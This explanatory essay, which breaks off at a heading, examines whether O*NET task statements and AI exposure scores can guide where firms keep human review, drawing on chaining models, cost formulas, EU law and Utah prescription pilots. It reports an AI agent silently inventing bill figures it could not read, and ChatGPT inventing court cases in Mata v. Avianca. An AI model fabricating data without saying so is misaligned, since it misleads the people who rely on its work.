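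An economist studying what happened to exposed jobs around the release of ChatGPT may prefer old labels, because they are based on the AI of that time, but a manager deciding what to review next month needs to know what AI can do now.

It is hard to tell how far off the old labels are. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, older models scored tasks about 0.1 lower than newer models, which suggests that old labels are too low. But a newer model may give higher scores because AI has improved, because it has more information about recent AI, or just because it tends to score higher. Yin and colleagues therefore warn against updating the scores by running the old rubric on a new model, since this systematically biases the new scores relative to the originals.

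A better update would have the same panel of models rate every task twice, once assuming the AI of 2023 and once assuming current AI. The difference would be a cleaner estimate of progress, because any constant tendency to overrate exposure would cancel out. The models' training data on recent AI might still affect the ratings that assume 2023 AI.

Mouchel and colleagues have made their index easier to keep current. They publish dated releases, so users can compare a task's ratings over time. After the first full run of 131,572 ratings, their system rates a task again only if the news and research passages most relevant to it have changed. This keeps the evidence about AI up to date, but the task descriptions come from O*NET and can be much older.

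Outdated scores can leave gaps in human review. A firm that uses the 2023 labels to list where AI output might appear will leave out tasks labelled E0, including some that AI can now do. Staff may already be using AI for those tasks, and nobody will have decided who checks the results.

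## Whether a task statement is the right unit

Newer models and more raters can make an exposure score more reliable, but the score still covers a whole task statement. A person usually reviews something smaller, such as the citations in a brief before it goes to court. If a statement covers several steps and only one of them needs a check, even a perfectly accurate score won't show which one.

### One drafting task, step by step

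In O*NET OnLine's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*, the main drafting task begins "Prepare, edit, or review legal documents" and continues with examples that range from briefs to real estate closing statements. Suppose the document is a brief, the written argument that a lawyer submits to a court. Producing it takes at least four steps:

| Step | What the paralegal does | Where it is in O*NET's list |
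|---|---|---|
| Find sources | Looks for statutes and decisions that support the argument | A separate statement about gathering and analysing research material |
| Draft | Writes the brief | The statement about preparing legal documents |
| Check citations | Opens each cited case to confirm that it exists, is still valid and supports the point | No statement of its own |
| File | Submits the brief to the court | A separate statement about filing pleadings |

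The task list doesn't name citation checking, the step that catches cases AI has made up. The word "review" may include it, but could equally mean reading a contract the other side has sent.

An older version of the statement on O*NET OnLine has only the verb "prepare". The independent website Singulariki, which republishes O*NET data, gives this older version the 2023 label E1 (direct exposure) on its page *Prepare legal documents, including briefs, pleadings, appeals, wills, contracts*. Anyone who applies that label to the new wording will have a single score for both writing and reviewing documents, which a decision about oversight has to treat separately.

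The other documents in the same task statement need different checks. A contract may cite no cases, but its figures must match what the parties agreed. A will can be invalid because of how it was signed.

The timing of the check also matters. If the paralegal looks up the cases before AI drafts the brief, she can easily drop a bad one, but after the draft is written, half the argument may depend on it.

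### What experts made of task descriptions

Raters can imagine the steps that a task statement leaves out, but they may not all imagine the same ones. Kalamova's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* describes how this worked out when the OECD asked 12 computer scientists in July 2022 how confident they were that AI could carry out 13 tasks from six occupations. The tasks came from German and American tests for certifying workers, and some had much longer descriptions than anything in O*NET.

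On nine of the 13 tasks, at least seven of the 12 experts gave the same yes or no answer. The experts also differed in general optimism, with each expert's average confidence across all tasks falling between 30 and 73 percent.

Some of the disagreement came from the task descriptions. One task was to build a 3D computer model of a part, which could have been anything from a cup to a car. Some experts searched the internet to find out what the work involved. Some had a general-purpose AI in mind and others a specialised system. In a second exercise that September, experts asked whether the machine was meant to work alone or assist a person. Anyone deciding on human review would need an answer to that question before using the ratings.

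Tasks with short descriptions mostly got higher ratings. The experts were 35 percent confident about a manicure, which had a short description, and 19 percent confident about chemically waving hair, which had a long one. Kalamova suggests that a short description may hide a task's difficulties, or that these tasks may have been easier. The exercise can't separate the two explanations. If short descriptions do hide difficulties, O*NET's one-sentence statements probably make work look more exposed than it is.

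The experts liked having each task broken into subtasks because AI could do some and not others. For office documents, for example, they thought AI could manage grammar and spelling but would have more trouble writing suitably for the reader. They also warned that errors can build up when AI does several steps in a row.

In the September exercise, the OECD instead had experts rate broad capabilities, such as logical reasoning, for nine of the tasks. The experts found the categories vague and the scale confusing. Both exercises took place before ChatGPT, so the ratings are badly out of date, but vague descriptions would still be a problem when rating newer AI.

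### Smaller pieces and broader activities

Splitting the statements can give a more precise unit. Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026), in *Where can AI be used?*, used language models to break O*NET's entries into pairs of a verb and an object. "Acquire, distribute, and store supplies" became three pairs. O*NET's 20,950 tasks and broader activities yielded 40,825 pairs, about two per entry, and 15,989 of those pairs were distinct. The researchers then arranged the pairs in an ontology, a hierarchy that groups activities by what they do.

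Cai and colleagues found that O*NET's hierarchy separates work that seems to belong together. Their example is six Detailed Work Activities (DWAs) that all involve inspection. Two are listed under inspecting equipment, three under monitoring processes, and one, taking equipment apart to look for faults, under handling and moving objects. They picked these six to illustrate the problem, so the example doesn't show how common it is. Still, a manager who searched only one branch for all the checking work in a company would miss some of it.

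In the new ontology, all six come under "Inspect". Cai and colleagues argue that if AI can inspect equipment, it may well be able to inspect shipments too. This is a reasonable guess about what AI can do, but it doesn't show that both tasks need the same human review. A missed fault in a shipment may mean a refund, while one in an aircraft engine can kill people. Splitting a task statement into smaller pieces doesn't add information about the consequences of a mistake. "Prepare brief" is more precise than the full statement, but it leaves out who will rely on the brief.

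DWAs are more uniform than task statements, but they lose even more of the setting. Lawyers, paralegals, legal secretaries, arbitrators and judges' clerks all do Singulariki's *prepare legal documents*, for example. It includes an arbitrator's task of preparing settlement agreements for the parties to sign and a clerk's task of keeping a judge's law library up to date. An error in a settlement could bind someone to terms they never accepted, while an outdated book in the library does no harm until somebody relies on it.

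The occupation is often the best clue in O*NET to who receives the work and what depends on it. Detailed work activities (DWAs), which group similar tasks across occupations, may help a company find other uses for a drafting tool, but they are usually worse than task statements for deciding what to review.

### When AI does several steps in a row

Even a complete list of steps leaves out how the steps connect. This matters because people can give AI several steps at once and then look only at the final result.

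Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, built an economic model of this choice. A firm has to complete a fixed sequence of steps at the lowest cost. For each step, a person can do the work by hand, or AI can do it and a person checks the output. AI can also do several neighbouring steps in a row, called a chain, with a person checking only the output of the last one. If the result is wrong, AI repeats the whole chain until it gets it right. The expected human time is:

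time for a chain = time for one check of the last step ÷ probability that AI gets every step right

Adding a step to the chain makes failure more likely, but it saves the time a person would have spent on that step. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps. To make it concrete, suppose the steps belong to a paralegal who is summarising the law on some question, and the times are in minutes:

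| Step | By hand | One check of AI's output | AI's success rate | Expected time with AI and a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find sources | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Confirm they are still valid | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Draft the summary | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm decides on each step separately, the paralegal finds and confirms the sources by hand, and AI drafts the summary. This takes 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three steps as a chain, the expected time is 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The fastest arrangement gives AI a step that it gets wrong 70 percent of the time, and nobody checks that step's output directly.

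The order of the steps can also change the answer. In another of the paper's examples, two steps each take 8 minutes by hand and 6 to check, and AI succeeds at each 70 percent of the time. Two harder steps each take 6 minutes by hand and 3.5 to check, and AI succeeds at each 30 percent of the time. If easy and hard steps alternate, the firm does best without AI, at 28 minutes. If the two easy steps are next to each other, AI can do both with one check, and the total falls to about 24 minutes. An inventory would list the same four steps with the same scores in both cases.

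In the model, the person who checks the last step recognises every failure. This is a strong assumption for a paralegal who spends four minutes reading a summary, since a case that a higher court has overturned looks like any other case. In the three-step example, AI gets everything right in only 26 percent of attempts. If she missed one in ten of the bad summaries, she would accept about 26 good summaries and 7 bad ones per 100 attempts, so 22 percent of those she accepted would be wrong. If she did the first two steps herself without mistakes and AI only drafted the summary, the same miss rate would leave about 1 percent of accepted summaries wrong.

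This calculation goes beyond the paper, which is about costs, not safety. It suggests that firms will be tempted to check at the end of a chain even where an earlier check would prevent far more errors.

This problem could get worse as firms redesign jobs. In the model's long-run version, a worker responsible for a chain needs only the skill to check its last step, so the firm could hire someone who is good at judging summaries but has never had to check whether a case is still valid.

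### Evidence for chaining

To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues needed to know which tasks people do one after another. O*NET doesn't record this, so they gave GPT-5-mini each occupation's full task list and asked it for the most reasonable order. They combined this order with the 2023 exposure labels and with records of which tasks people use Claude for.

Runs of consecutive tasks with recorded AI use averaged 1.45 tasks, longer than when the researchers shuffled the tasks at random. A task was also 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to have recorded AI use if the task immediately before or after it did, comparing tasks within the same group of occupations or the same detailed work activity (DWA). That difference is fairly large, since only 13 percent of all tasks had any recorded AI use. AI use two tasks away made almost no difference.

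The weak point is the order of the tasks. A paralegal's tasks have no natural order, and a language model asked to arrange them may put similar ones side by side. If people use AI for similar tasks, those tasks would then form runs even if nobody chained them. Comparing tasks within the same DWA reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it. The researchers got similar results with ten other prompts, and their method recovered much of the true order in processes where they knew it. These results are reassuring, but less so for occupations whose tasks have no natural order.

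They also used a catalogue from the American Productivity & Quality Center, in which practitioners list 13,482 steps of business processes, in 525 groups, in the order they do them. The runs averaged only 1.16 steps, though this was again longer than chance would produce. Processes whose exposed steps were more scattered also had less AI use, as the theory predicts. The researchers found no clear effect of this kind in the O*NET data. The catalogue's step order is better than O*NET's, but its information on AI is worse because the researchers had to copy each step's labels from the most similar O*NET task.

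Demirer and colleagues describe all of these results as associations. The data combine conversations from many users, so AI use for two neighbouring tasks may come from people who have never worked together. The tests also count any AI use, whether or not a person checked the output. The results are therefore some evidence that AI use clusters, but hardly any evidence that people review only the end of a chain.

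### Inside the workflow

Recordings of people at work give a closer view. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave 16 computer tasks, such as analysing data or designing a web page, to four AI agent setups and 48 freelancers with relevant experience, three per task. The freelancers could use any tools they liked. The researchers recorded keystrokes, mouse actions and screenshots, and used a language model to turn the recordings into lists of steps.

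At this level, people and agents shared 83 percent of their steps, nearly always in the same order. But the agents wrote programs for almost everything, including visual design, while people mostly used ordinary software. On tasks where both succeeded, agents took 88.3 percent less time, but their success rates across all tasks were 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower than people's.

Some failures would have been hard to see in the finished work. One agent had trouble reading company reports that the user had supplied and looked for reports online instead. Another couldn't read the numbers in images of bills, so it made up plausible ones and entered them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Someone who checked only whether the spreadsheet was tidy and added up would have accepted it. Finding the error required comparing the numbers with the bills, a step that a task description like "enter billing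 data" doesn't include.

These agents are now well behind current ones, so their success rates are a poor guide to what AI gets wrong today. The observation about where errors are hard to notice will probably stay true for longer.

About a quarter of the human workflows in the study involved AI tools. People who used AI for particular steps kept most of their usual workflow and were 24.3 percent faster than people who didn't use AI. Those who had AI do the whole task were 17.7 percent slower, in part because they spent time reviewing and fixing its output. The second figure is unreliable because it comes from only about three workflows, as three quarters of the AI users were in the first group. Wang and colleagues add that people who handed over whole tasks tended to have less expertise, which could also explain why they were slower.

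In one demonstration, an agent failed when it tried a whole task alone. When a person first found the right files and the agent then did the analysis, they produced a correct result 68.7 percent faster than a person working alone. A single score for the task would have been wrong for one of these steps.

### Work that the lists leave out

The people who handed whole tasks to AI took on new steps, such as explaining the work to the AI and debugging its programs. Such steps can take years to reach O*NET's list. Demirer and colleagues' model also leaves out new steps, because it keeps the set of steps fixed. A firm that plans its staffing from either the list or the model will tend to leave out the hours people spend checking AI.

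Inventories also leave out much of how colleagues help each other. Putka and colleagues point out that O*NET has no lists of contextual performance, the psychological term for behaviour that supports other people and the organisation, such as volunteering to train a new colleague. They expect AI to affect this behaviour much less than it affects tasks, and propose having language models draft a list of such behaviours for each occupation.

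Some of this behaviour is informal review. A paralegal who overhears that a client has moved, and tells a colleague to correct the address in a draft, prevents an error that no procedure would have caught. If AI takes over the drafting, the paralegal may have no colleague to tell, and an exposure score for the drafting task does not reflect this loss.

Some task statements mention coordination. The paralegal tasks in O*NET OnLine's *Occupation keyword search* include "Direct and coordinate law office activity, including delivery of subpoenas." But this is a general duty, and it doesn't show which pieces of work depend on one another. Putka and colleagues say that a score for a whole occupation can miss such dependencies if it only adds up scores for single tasks, so they suggest that O*NET also have AI models rate each occupation as a whole. Those ratings might give a better picture of the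 job, but they wouldn't help anyone decide where in the work to put a human check.

The person who reviews a piece of work often has a different occupation from the person who does it. O*NET OnLine describes paralegals as assisting lawyers, and the lawyer answers for a paralegal's draft. However, O*NET lists the two occupations' tasks separately and doesn't link the draft to the lawyer who reviews it. A manager who studies only the paralegal's tasks could conclude that nobody reviews the draft, or add a check that the lawyer already does.

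The opposite mistake is more dangerous. The paralegal may send on an AI draft because the lawyer will read it, while the lawyer assumes the paralegal has opened every case. Demirer and colleagues include a cost for passing work from one person to another, because the recipient has to learn what the other person did and what state the work is in. With an AI draft, the lawyer would need to learn things including which steps AI did and which citations a person has checked. Whether the law requires the lawyer to check those citations again is a separate question.

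### Why a standard list is still useful

Defenders of O*NET can fairly reply that it has to cover the whole economy and was never meant to describe a single office's workflow. A list that followed every firm's steps would make comparison impossible. One law firm might divide a brief into four steps and another into fifteen, so if each reviewed three steps, researchers could not tell from those counts which firm was more careful. A standard list lets researchers compare paralegals with accountants, or this year's scores with last year's.

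The alternatives also have faults. Job advertisements are newer and show more of the variety within an occupation, but Putka and colleagues note that they have no common quality standards and are written partly to attract applicants. The catalogue of business processes has the order that O*NET lacks, but it covers only operational processes such as procurement and customer service.

Even the studies that show the limits of task statements depend on O*NET. Cai and colleagues built their ontology from its entries, Wang and colleagues used it to choose representative tasks, and Demirer and colleagues needed its labels because the catalogue they studied had none.

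This is a good reason to keep the standard list, but not to base decisions about review on it alone. A firm can use O*NET to check that it hasn't overlooked a whole area of work, then write out the steps of each task that involves AI, in order, with the person who receives the result. If it records the O*NET task number next to each step, it can still compare its work with other firms'. For example, a firm could list the draft, the citation check and the lawyer's approval as three separate lines under 1634, the number for the older version of the paralegal's drafting task.

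## What a decision to keep human review depends on

Once a firm has written out the steps in which it uses AI, it has to decide which outputs a person will check. That depends mainly on how often AI makes a harmful mistake, how much damage the mistake does, how likely a reviewer is to catch it, and what the review costs. Exposure scores measure none of these, so one task can need human review while another with the same score does not.

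### When a check pays for itself

A short calculation combines four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that an output contains a harmful error
- *L* is the loss if the error takes effect
- *d* is the share of harmful errors that a reviewer catches
- *c* is the cost of reviewing one output

Without review, the expected loss per output is *p* × *L*. With review, the firm pays *c* and still loses *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* on average, because some errors get through. Review pays when it prevents more loss than it costs:

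*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

This assumes that the reviewer sees the output before it takes effect and that correcting an error costs next to nothing.

Suppose AI drafts two kinds of letter for a paralegal. One confirms a meeting, and the other tells a client the last day she can sue. AI writes both in seconds, so they are equally exposed. For both, *p* is 5 percent, *d* is 60 percent, and *c* is $3, the price of a few minutes of the paralegal's time.

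| | Meeting letter | Deadline letter |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from an error (*L*) | $50 | $20,000 |
| Loss that a review prevents (*p* × *d* × *L*) | $1.50 | $600 |
| Cost of the review (*c*) | $3 | $3 |
| Loss that remains (*p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*) | $1 | $400 |

Checking the meeting letter costs twice what it saves, and checking the deadline letter saves 200 times what it costs. Checking breaks even when the loss is *c* ÷ (*p* × *d*), or $100.

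Rough guesses are often good enough for this. If *p* were really 10 percent, the break-even loss would be $50, and if it were 2.5 percent, $200. The deadline letter is far above either figure. Checking it would still pay if AI got only one deadline in 3,000 wrong, so a better model wouldn't by itself make the check unnecessary. (A reviewer who almost never finds a mistake may stop looking properly, which would lower *d*.)

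Both *p* and *d* depend on the kind of error, and studies of deployed systems have measured them for only some kinds. Searching a legal database for a case name will catch almost every invented case, but it won't show whether a real case supports the argument. A firm that uses one value of *d* for "checking the brief" will probably overestimate how often it catches the second kind of error.

### When a check is not enough

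Even with review, each deadline letter carries an expected loss of $400. Whether that is too much depends on what happens without AI. Suppose AI saves $80 of work per letter, and a paralegal who writes the letter herself gets the deadline wrong 1 percent of the time, for an expected loss of $200. With AI and one $3 review, the net cost is 400 + 3 − 80 = $323. That is more than $200, so the firm should leave this letter to the paralegal, even though review is worth its cost by the formula.

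A second reviewer might change the answer. If he catches 60 percent of the errors that the first reviewer missed, the remaining loss falls to $160 and the net cost to 160 + 6 − 80 = $86. But if both reviewers rely on the same wrong date in the case file, they will miss the same error, and the second review will add $3 without preventing any loss. A fair comparison would also have a colleague check the paralegal's own letters, which would lower their cost to about $83. The two arrangements would then cost about the same, and the choice would depend on numbers that nobody knows this precisely.

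If no affordable form of review reduces the remaining loss to a level the firm can accept, the firm shouldn't delegate the task to AI. Requiring a person to check the output anyway would still leave the loss too high, and the firm could then blame the reviewer for it.

### Averages within a task

An inventory would probably list both letters under one task, preparing correspondence. Suppose the office sends 1,000 letters a year, of which five give deadlines and the rest resemble the meeting letter. The average loss from an error is then about $150, which is above the break-even point, so by the formula, the office should check every letter. Checking them all costs $3,000 and prevents about $4,490 of losses, for a gain of about $1,490.

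If the paralegal checks only the five deadline letters, the review costs $15 and prevents $3,000 of losses, a gain of $2,985. Splitting the task this way doubles the gain, provided that someone can reliably recognise the five letters. The firm could not have found this solution from a single rating for the whole task, even a perfectly accurate one.

### Reversibility and accountability

The formula has one value for *L*, but the loss often depends on when someone notices the error. Suppose a letter gives 30 June as the last day to sue, and the true deadline is 20 June. If a reviewer finds the mistake on 10 June, a phone call can fix it, but by 21 June the client has lost her claim. A check after the letter has gone out can prevent only the part of the loss that someone can still undo, so that part should replace *L* in the formula. It may remain most of the $50 for several days with the meeting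 letter, but it drops from $20,000 to zero when the deadline passes with the deadline letter.

Comparing expected losses is not enough when a single loss could ruin an organisation. A 10 percent chance of losing $20,000 and a one in 10,000 chance of losing $20 million have the same expected loss of $2,000. A small law firm could survive several losses of $20,000, but a single loss of $20 million would close it. The firm might reasonably insist on human review of the rarer risk, or refuse to delegate the work, even if AI does better on average.

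The decision also depends on whose losses the firm counts. The client with the wrong deadline loses $20,000, but the firm pays only if she finds out and makes a claim. If one such client in 250 did so, the firm's expected loss from an error would be $80, below the break-even point. A manager who looked only at the firm's costs would then drop a check that prevents $600 of harm per letter.

Accountability partly addresses this, because a firm that must compensate its clients has a reason to count their losses. It also has a value that the formula leaves out. Someone who has been harmed may want to know who made the decision, hear the reasons and have it reconsidered. A reviewer who catches no errors is worth nothing in the formula, but a client may still be entitled to an answer from a named person. Appointing a responsible person does not necessarily improve the work, however, and may not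 raise *d* at all.

### When the ratings are wrong

A firm with hundreds of tasks is unlikely to estimate all four quantities for each one, so it may want to use a rating to pick out the tasks that need review. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tasks need review, and the rating flags 80 percent of those 100 (its sensitivity) and clears 80 percent of the other 900 (its specificity). It then misses 20 tasks that need review and flags 180 that don't, so only 80 of the 260 flagged tasks, or 31 percent, need review.

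For an exposure score, 80 percent is a generous assumption. Raters often agree on the exposure label for only about two thirds of tasks, and the labels measure time saved rather than the need for review. To find the true figures, someone would first have to determine which tasks in a sample need review. Any published risk score would need the same test.

Missing a needed review costs far more than doing a needless one. Suppose the tasks that need review are all like the deadline letter, the others are all like the meeting letter, and each task produces one output. A needless review then wastes $1.50, the $3 it costs minus the $1.50 in losses it prevents. A missed review costs $597, as much as 398 needless reviews.

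Whether the firm should flag almost everything depends on what a review costs. The table compares four rules with a perfect screen, at $3 per review and at $60, which might pay for an hour's work. The cautious screen has a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 50 percent.

| Rule | Missed | Needless | Extra cost at $3 per review | Extra cost at $60 per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen with 80% for both | 20 | 180 | $12,210 | $21,330 |
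| Cautious screen | 5 | 450 | $3,660 | $29,025 |
| Check everything | 0 | 900 | $1,350 | $52,650 |
| Check nothing | 100 | 0 | $59,700 | $54,000 |

When a review costs $3, the firm does best to review everything without a screen, because that is cheaper than even a few misses. When a review costs $60, checking everything is barely better than checking nothing, and the 80 percent screen is clearly the best of the four options. So an imperfect rating is most useful where careful review is expensive.

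These figures leave out the effect of needless reviews on the reviewers. If checking all 1,000 outputs made reviewers less attentive and *d* fell from 60 to 50 percent, errors in the 100 important tasks would cost another $10,000. That would cancel most of the advantage that checking everything has at $3.

Needless reviews and missed reviews also affect different people. Staff notice needless reviews every day and complain about them, but a missed review goes unnoticed until something goes wrong, and then a client may bear the loss. A firm that adjusts its rules in response to complaints will therefore tend to drop checks, including some it needs.

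### Where the law requires oversight

The law requires a person to be involved in some work, whatever the firm's calculation shows. These rules mostly depend on what an AI system is for, how a decision affects someone, or who signs a document, and a task inventory records none of these.

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas, such as employment, education and the administration of justice. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), whether a system falls under Annex III depends only on whether its intended purpose includes one of these uses. A provider can't avoid the high-risk classification just by adding a human reviewer. This makes sense, since otherwise a company could get around the Act's oversight rules by promising oversight of its own design.

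Legal research shows how use and task differ. Annex III covers AI meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret the law and apply it to facts. This would normally include a judge's clerk using AI to find precedents, but not a paralegal running the same search for a law firm. O*NET puts both under very similar activities. The provider's marketing can also matter. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft guidelines as creating a presumption that broadly marketed general-purpose systems have high-risk purposes, unless the provider consistently excludes those purposes. DLA Piper mentions legal research among the advertised uses that relate to Annex III.

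Tasks do matter for an exemption. A system with a listed use can avoid the high-risk class if it doesn't profile people and, for instance, performs only a narrow procedural task, prepares for a human assessment, or improves work that a person has already finished. Software that sorts incoming court documents by type might qualify. But the Commission's draft treats linked components as a single system when their combined output materially influences a decision about someone, and it also covers AI agents that carry out a series of connected actions. A company therefore can't split a high-risk process into harmless-looking tasks and claim the exemption for each.

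Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit each system's risk, autonomy and setting. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article generally requires a person to approve every output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

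These duties will start in December 2027 at the earliest. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them and exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a person's protection from automated decisions depends on how the decision affects them. Since 2018, it has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises, but under the first two the person can still ask for human intervention and contest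 the result. If a legal charity let AI decide who gets free representation, a refusal could well fall under Article 22, while the AI's choice of appointment times for the same applicants would not.

A person who signs off on whatever the computer recommends doesn't satisfy this rule. European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, even though the lender formally makes the choice.

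Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court called this responsibility personal and said that the signer can't leave it to a trusted subordinate or partner. So even if a paralegal's citation check prevents most errors, the lawyer must still exercise judgement on the filing.

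*Mata v. Avianca*, a case in a New York federal court, shows what can happen when the person who signs AI-assisted work does not check it. A passenger sued an airline over a knee injury. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research, and it made up court decisions. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading the cases it cited. When the court asked for copies, the lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges named on the invented opinions. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance, but he faulted the lawyers for not checking the filing and for standing by the cases after the court questioned them.

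O*NET lists gathering legal research and filing pleadings as paralegal tasks, but the duty under Rule 11 belongs to the lawyer. That duty begins only with a filing, so an invented case in an internal memo would not break the rule until someone signed a court document that relied on it.

### How Utah loosens review as evidence comes in

Professional licensing comes closer to regulating a task, since it can allow only people with a particular licence to do something, such as prescribe medication. Utah has been testing what happens when the state relaxes such a rule. Its Office of AI Policy and the responsible regulator can temporarily change how a state rule applies to one company's AI product.

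Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports on a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatment. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's description of the three stages:

| Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
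| Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, and every case with an escalation or a side effect |

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* also mention two physicians and monthly samples, but ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one approving physician, then daily reviews, then weekly samples. The Utah office says pilots move out of supervision "on evidence, not on schedule." To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

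As in Utah's agreement with Legion, the company that renews psychiatric prescriptions, the task stays the same while the review loosens. The state's knowledge of *p* improves, but more slowly than the stages may suggest. If 100 patients have no serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as about 0.6 percent. That rate may be acceptable for a mild skin cream but would be alarming for a drug that can stop someone's heart.

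The pilot therefore also limits *L*. The AI can choose only from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and the system blocks or refers patients who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne. The office says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, which is the consideration the formula handles badly. After a critical failure or a severe adverse event, the company must go back to having a physician review every case.

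Agreement with physicians is an imperfect measure of *p*, because physicians also disagree with each other. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports early results from another company's system, which renews existing prescriptions. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of the AI's recommendations to renew. When a physician withheld approval to ask for more information, a second physician reviewed the case, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97 percent of the time.

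The same recommendations would fall short of a 95 percent target by one count and meet it by the other. The higher figure also overstates quality. The second physician reviewed only cases that the first had not approved, so this second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fairer test would have a second physician review some of the approved cases too.

An agreement rate also counts a trivial disagreement the same as a dangerous one. The Utah Office of AI Policy notes in its status report on this pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that Doctronic graded its disagreements by medical risk and that none exceeded "minor-to-moderate." Those grades are a rough measure of *L*, and the state needs both the grades and the agreement rate to judge whether it can relax review.

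Critics object to the whole approach. Utah's medical licensing board called for the renewal pilot's suspension in April 2026. The consumer group Public Citizen, in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), warns that human review could become "episodic rather than continuous." The worry is reasonable. Suppose Nolla's system writes 300 prescriptions a month in the last stage and begins to make a mistake in 1 percent of them. A monthly sample of 30 has a 26 percent chance of including at least one of these, so the mistake could easily go unnoticed for several months unless patients report side effects. By then the affected patients have used the treatment, and the review can protect only later patients.

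Accountability stays in place as physicians review fewer prescriptions. A licensed physician is the prescriber of record for every prescription, patients keep their right to sue, and the company must have insurance or cover claims itself. But in the last stage, nine out of ten of that physician's prescriptions may be ones that no physician has read. The arrangement helps a patient who wants compensation, but it gives the physician little chance to prevent harm, except by helping to set the system's rules in advance.

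The state also found that "renew a prescription" was too broad a unit for collecting evidence, just as "prepare correspondence" is for a law firm. Doctronic's renewal system was going to move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. The office changed this so that each group of medicines needs 250 prescriptions of its own. Under the old rule, 240 renewals of common blood pressure pills and ten of an antidepressant would have been enough to relax review for both.

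A law firm could copy the staged approach for its meeting letters by checking the first 100 before they go out, the next few hundred afterwards, and then a sample. It should keep checking letters about deadlines to sue before they go out, however good the AI's record becomes, because a review the following week may come after the client has lost her claim.

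## Attempts to rate tasks for risk and human involvement

Exposure scores don't measure how much damage a mistake would do or how much a person needs to be involved. Several projects have tried to rate one or the other across a whole inventory. If such ratings worked, a firm could look up which tasks need human review instead of estimating error rates and losses for each one.

### One rating for a whole occupation

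Some of O*NET's existing ratings of working conditions sound suitable, including consequence of error, the impact of decisions on co-workers or company results, and responsibility for the health and safety of other workers. According to Singulariki's *Consequence of Error*, workers rate from 1 to 5 how serious the result would usually be if they made a mistake that they couldn't easily correct. The average across 894 occupations is 3.03.

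Each occupation has only one rating for consequence of error, so every task in it gets the same value. O*NET's *Paralegals & Legal Assistants* includes both organising exhibits for a trial and preparing pleadings, the documents in which each side sets out its case. Someone can usually fix a misplaced exhibit in a few minutes, but a claim left out of a pleading may be lost. If paralegals rated the consequence of error at 3.5, both tasks would get 3.5, and any cutoff for human review would include both or neither.

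Combining the rating with exposure scores doesn't help. If a firm multiplied each task's exposure by the consequence-of-error rating to find tasks where AI is both useful and dangerous, it would multiply every paralegal task by the same 3.5, so the tasks would still be ranked by exposure alone.

A single rating for a job can also hide one dangerous task among many harmless ones. If 19 of the job's tasks deserve a 2.5 and one deserves a 5, the average is 2.6, below the figure for a typical occupation. Workers don't calculate an average when they answer, but the word "usually" in the question draws their attention to ordinary mistakes.

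The answers may also depend on checks that already exist. A paralegal whose drafts all go to a lawyer may consider her mistakes fairly harmless because the lawyer catches the bad ones. If the firm dropped the lawyer's review because of her low risk rating, it would remove the check that made the rating low.

The related items have similar limits. Judging by its name, the item on the impact of decisions concerns co-workers and the company, so a loss that falls only on a client may not count. Singulariki's *Work Outcomes and Results of Other Workers*, which averages 3.30, covers how responsible people are for what their colleagues produce. A high rating might help a firm find the people who already review others' work, but it doesn't show which work they check.

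A large employer could still use these items to choose which occupations to examine first, but it needs ratings that differ between tasks to decide what to review within an occupation.

### How much involvement people want

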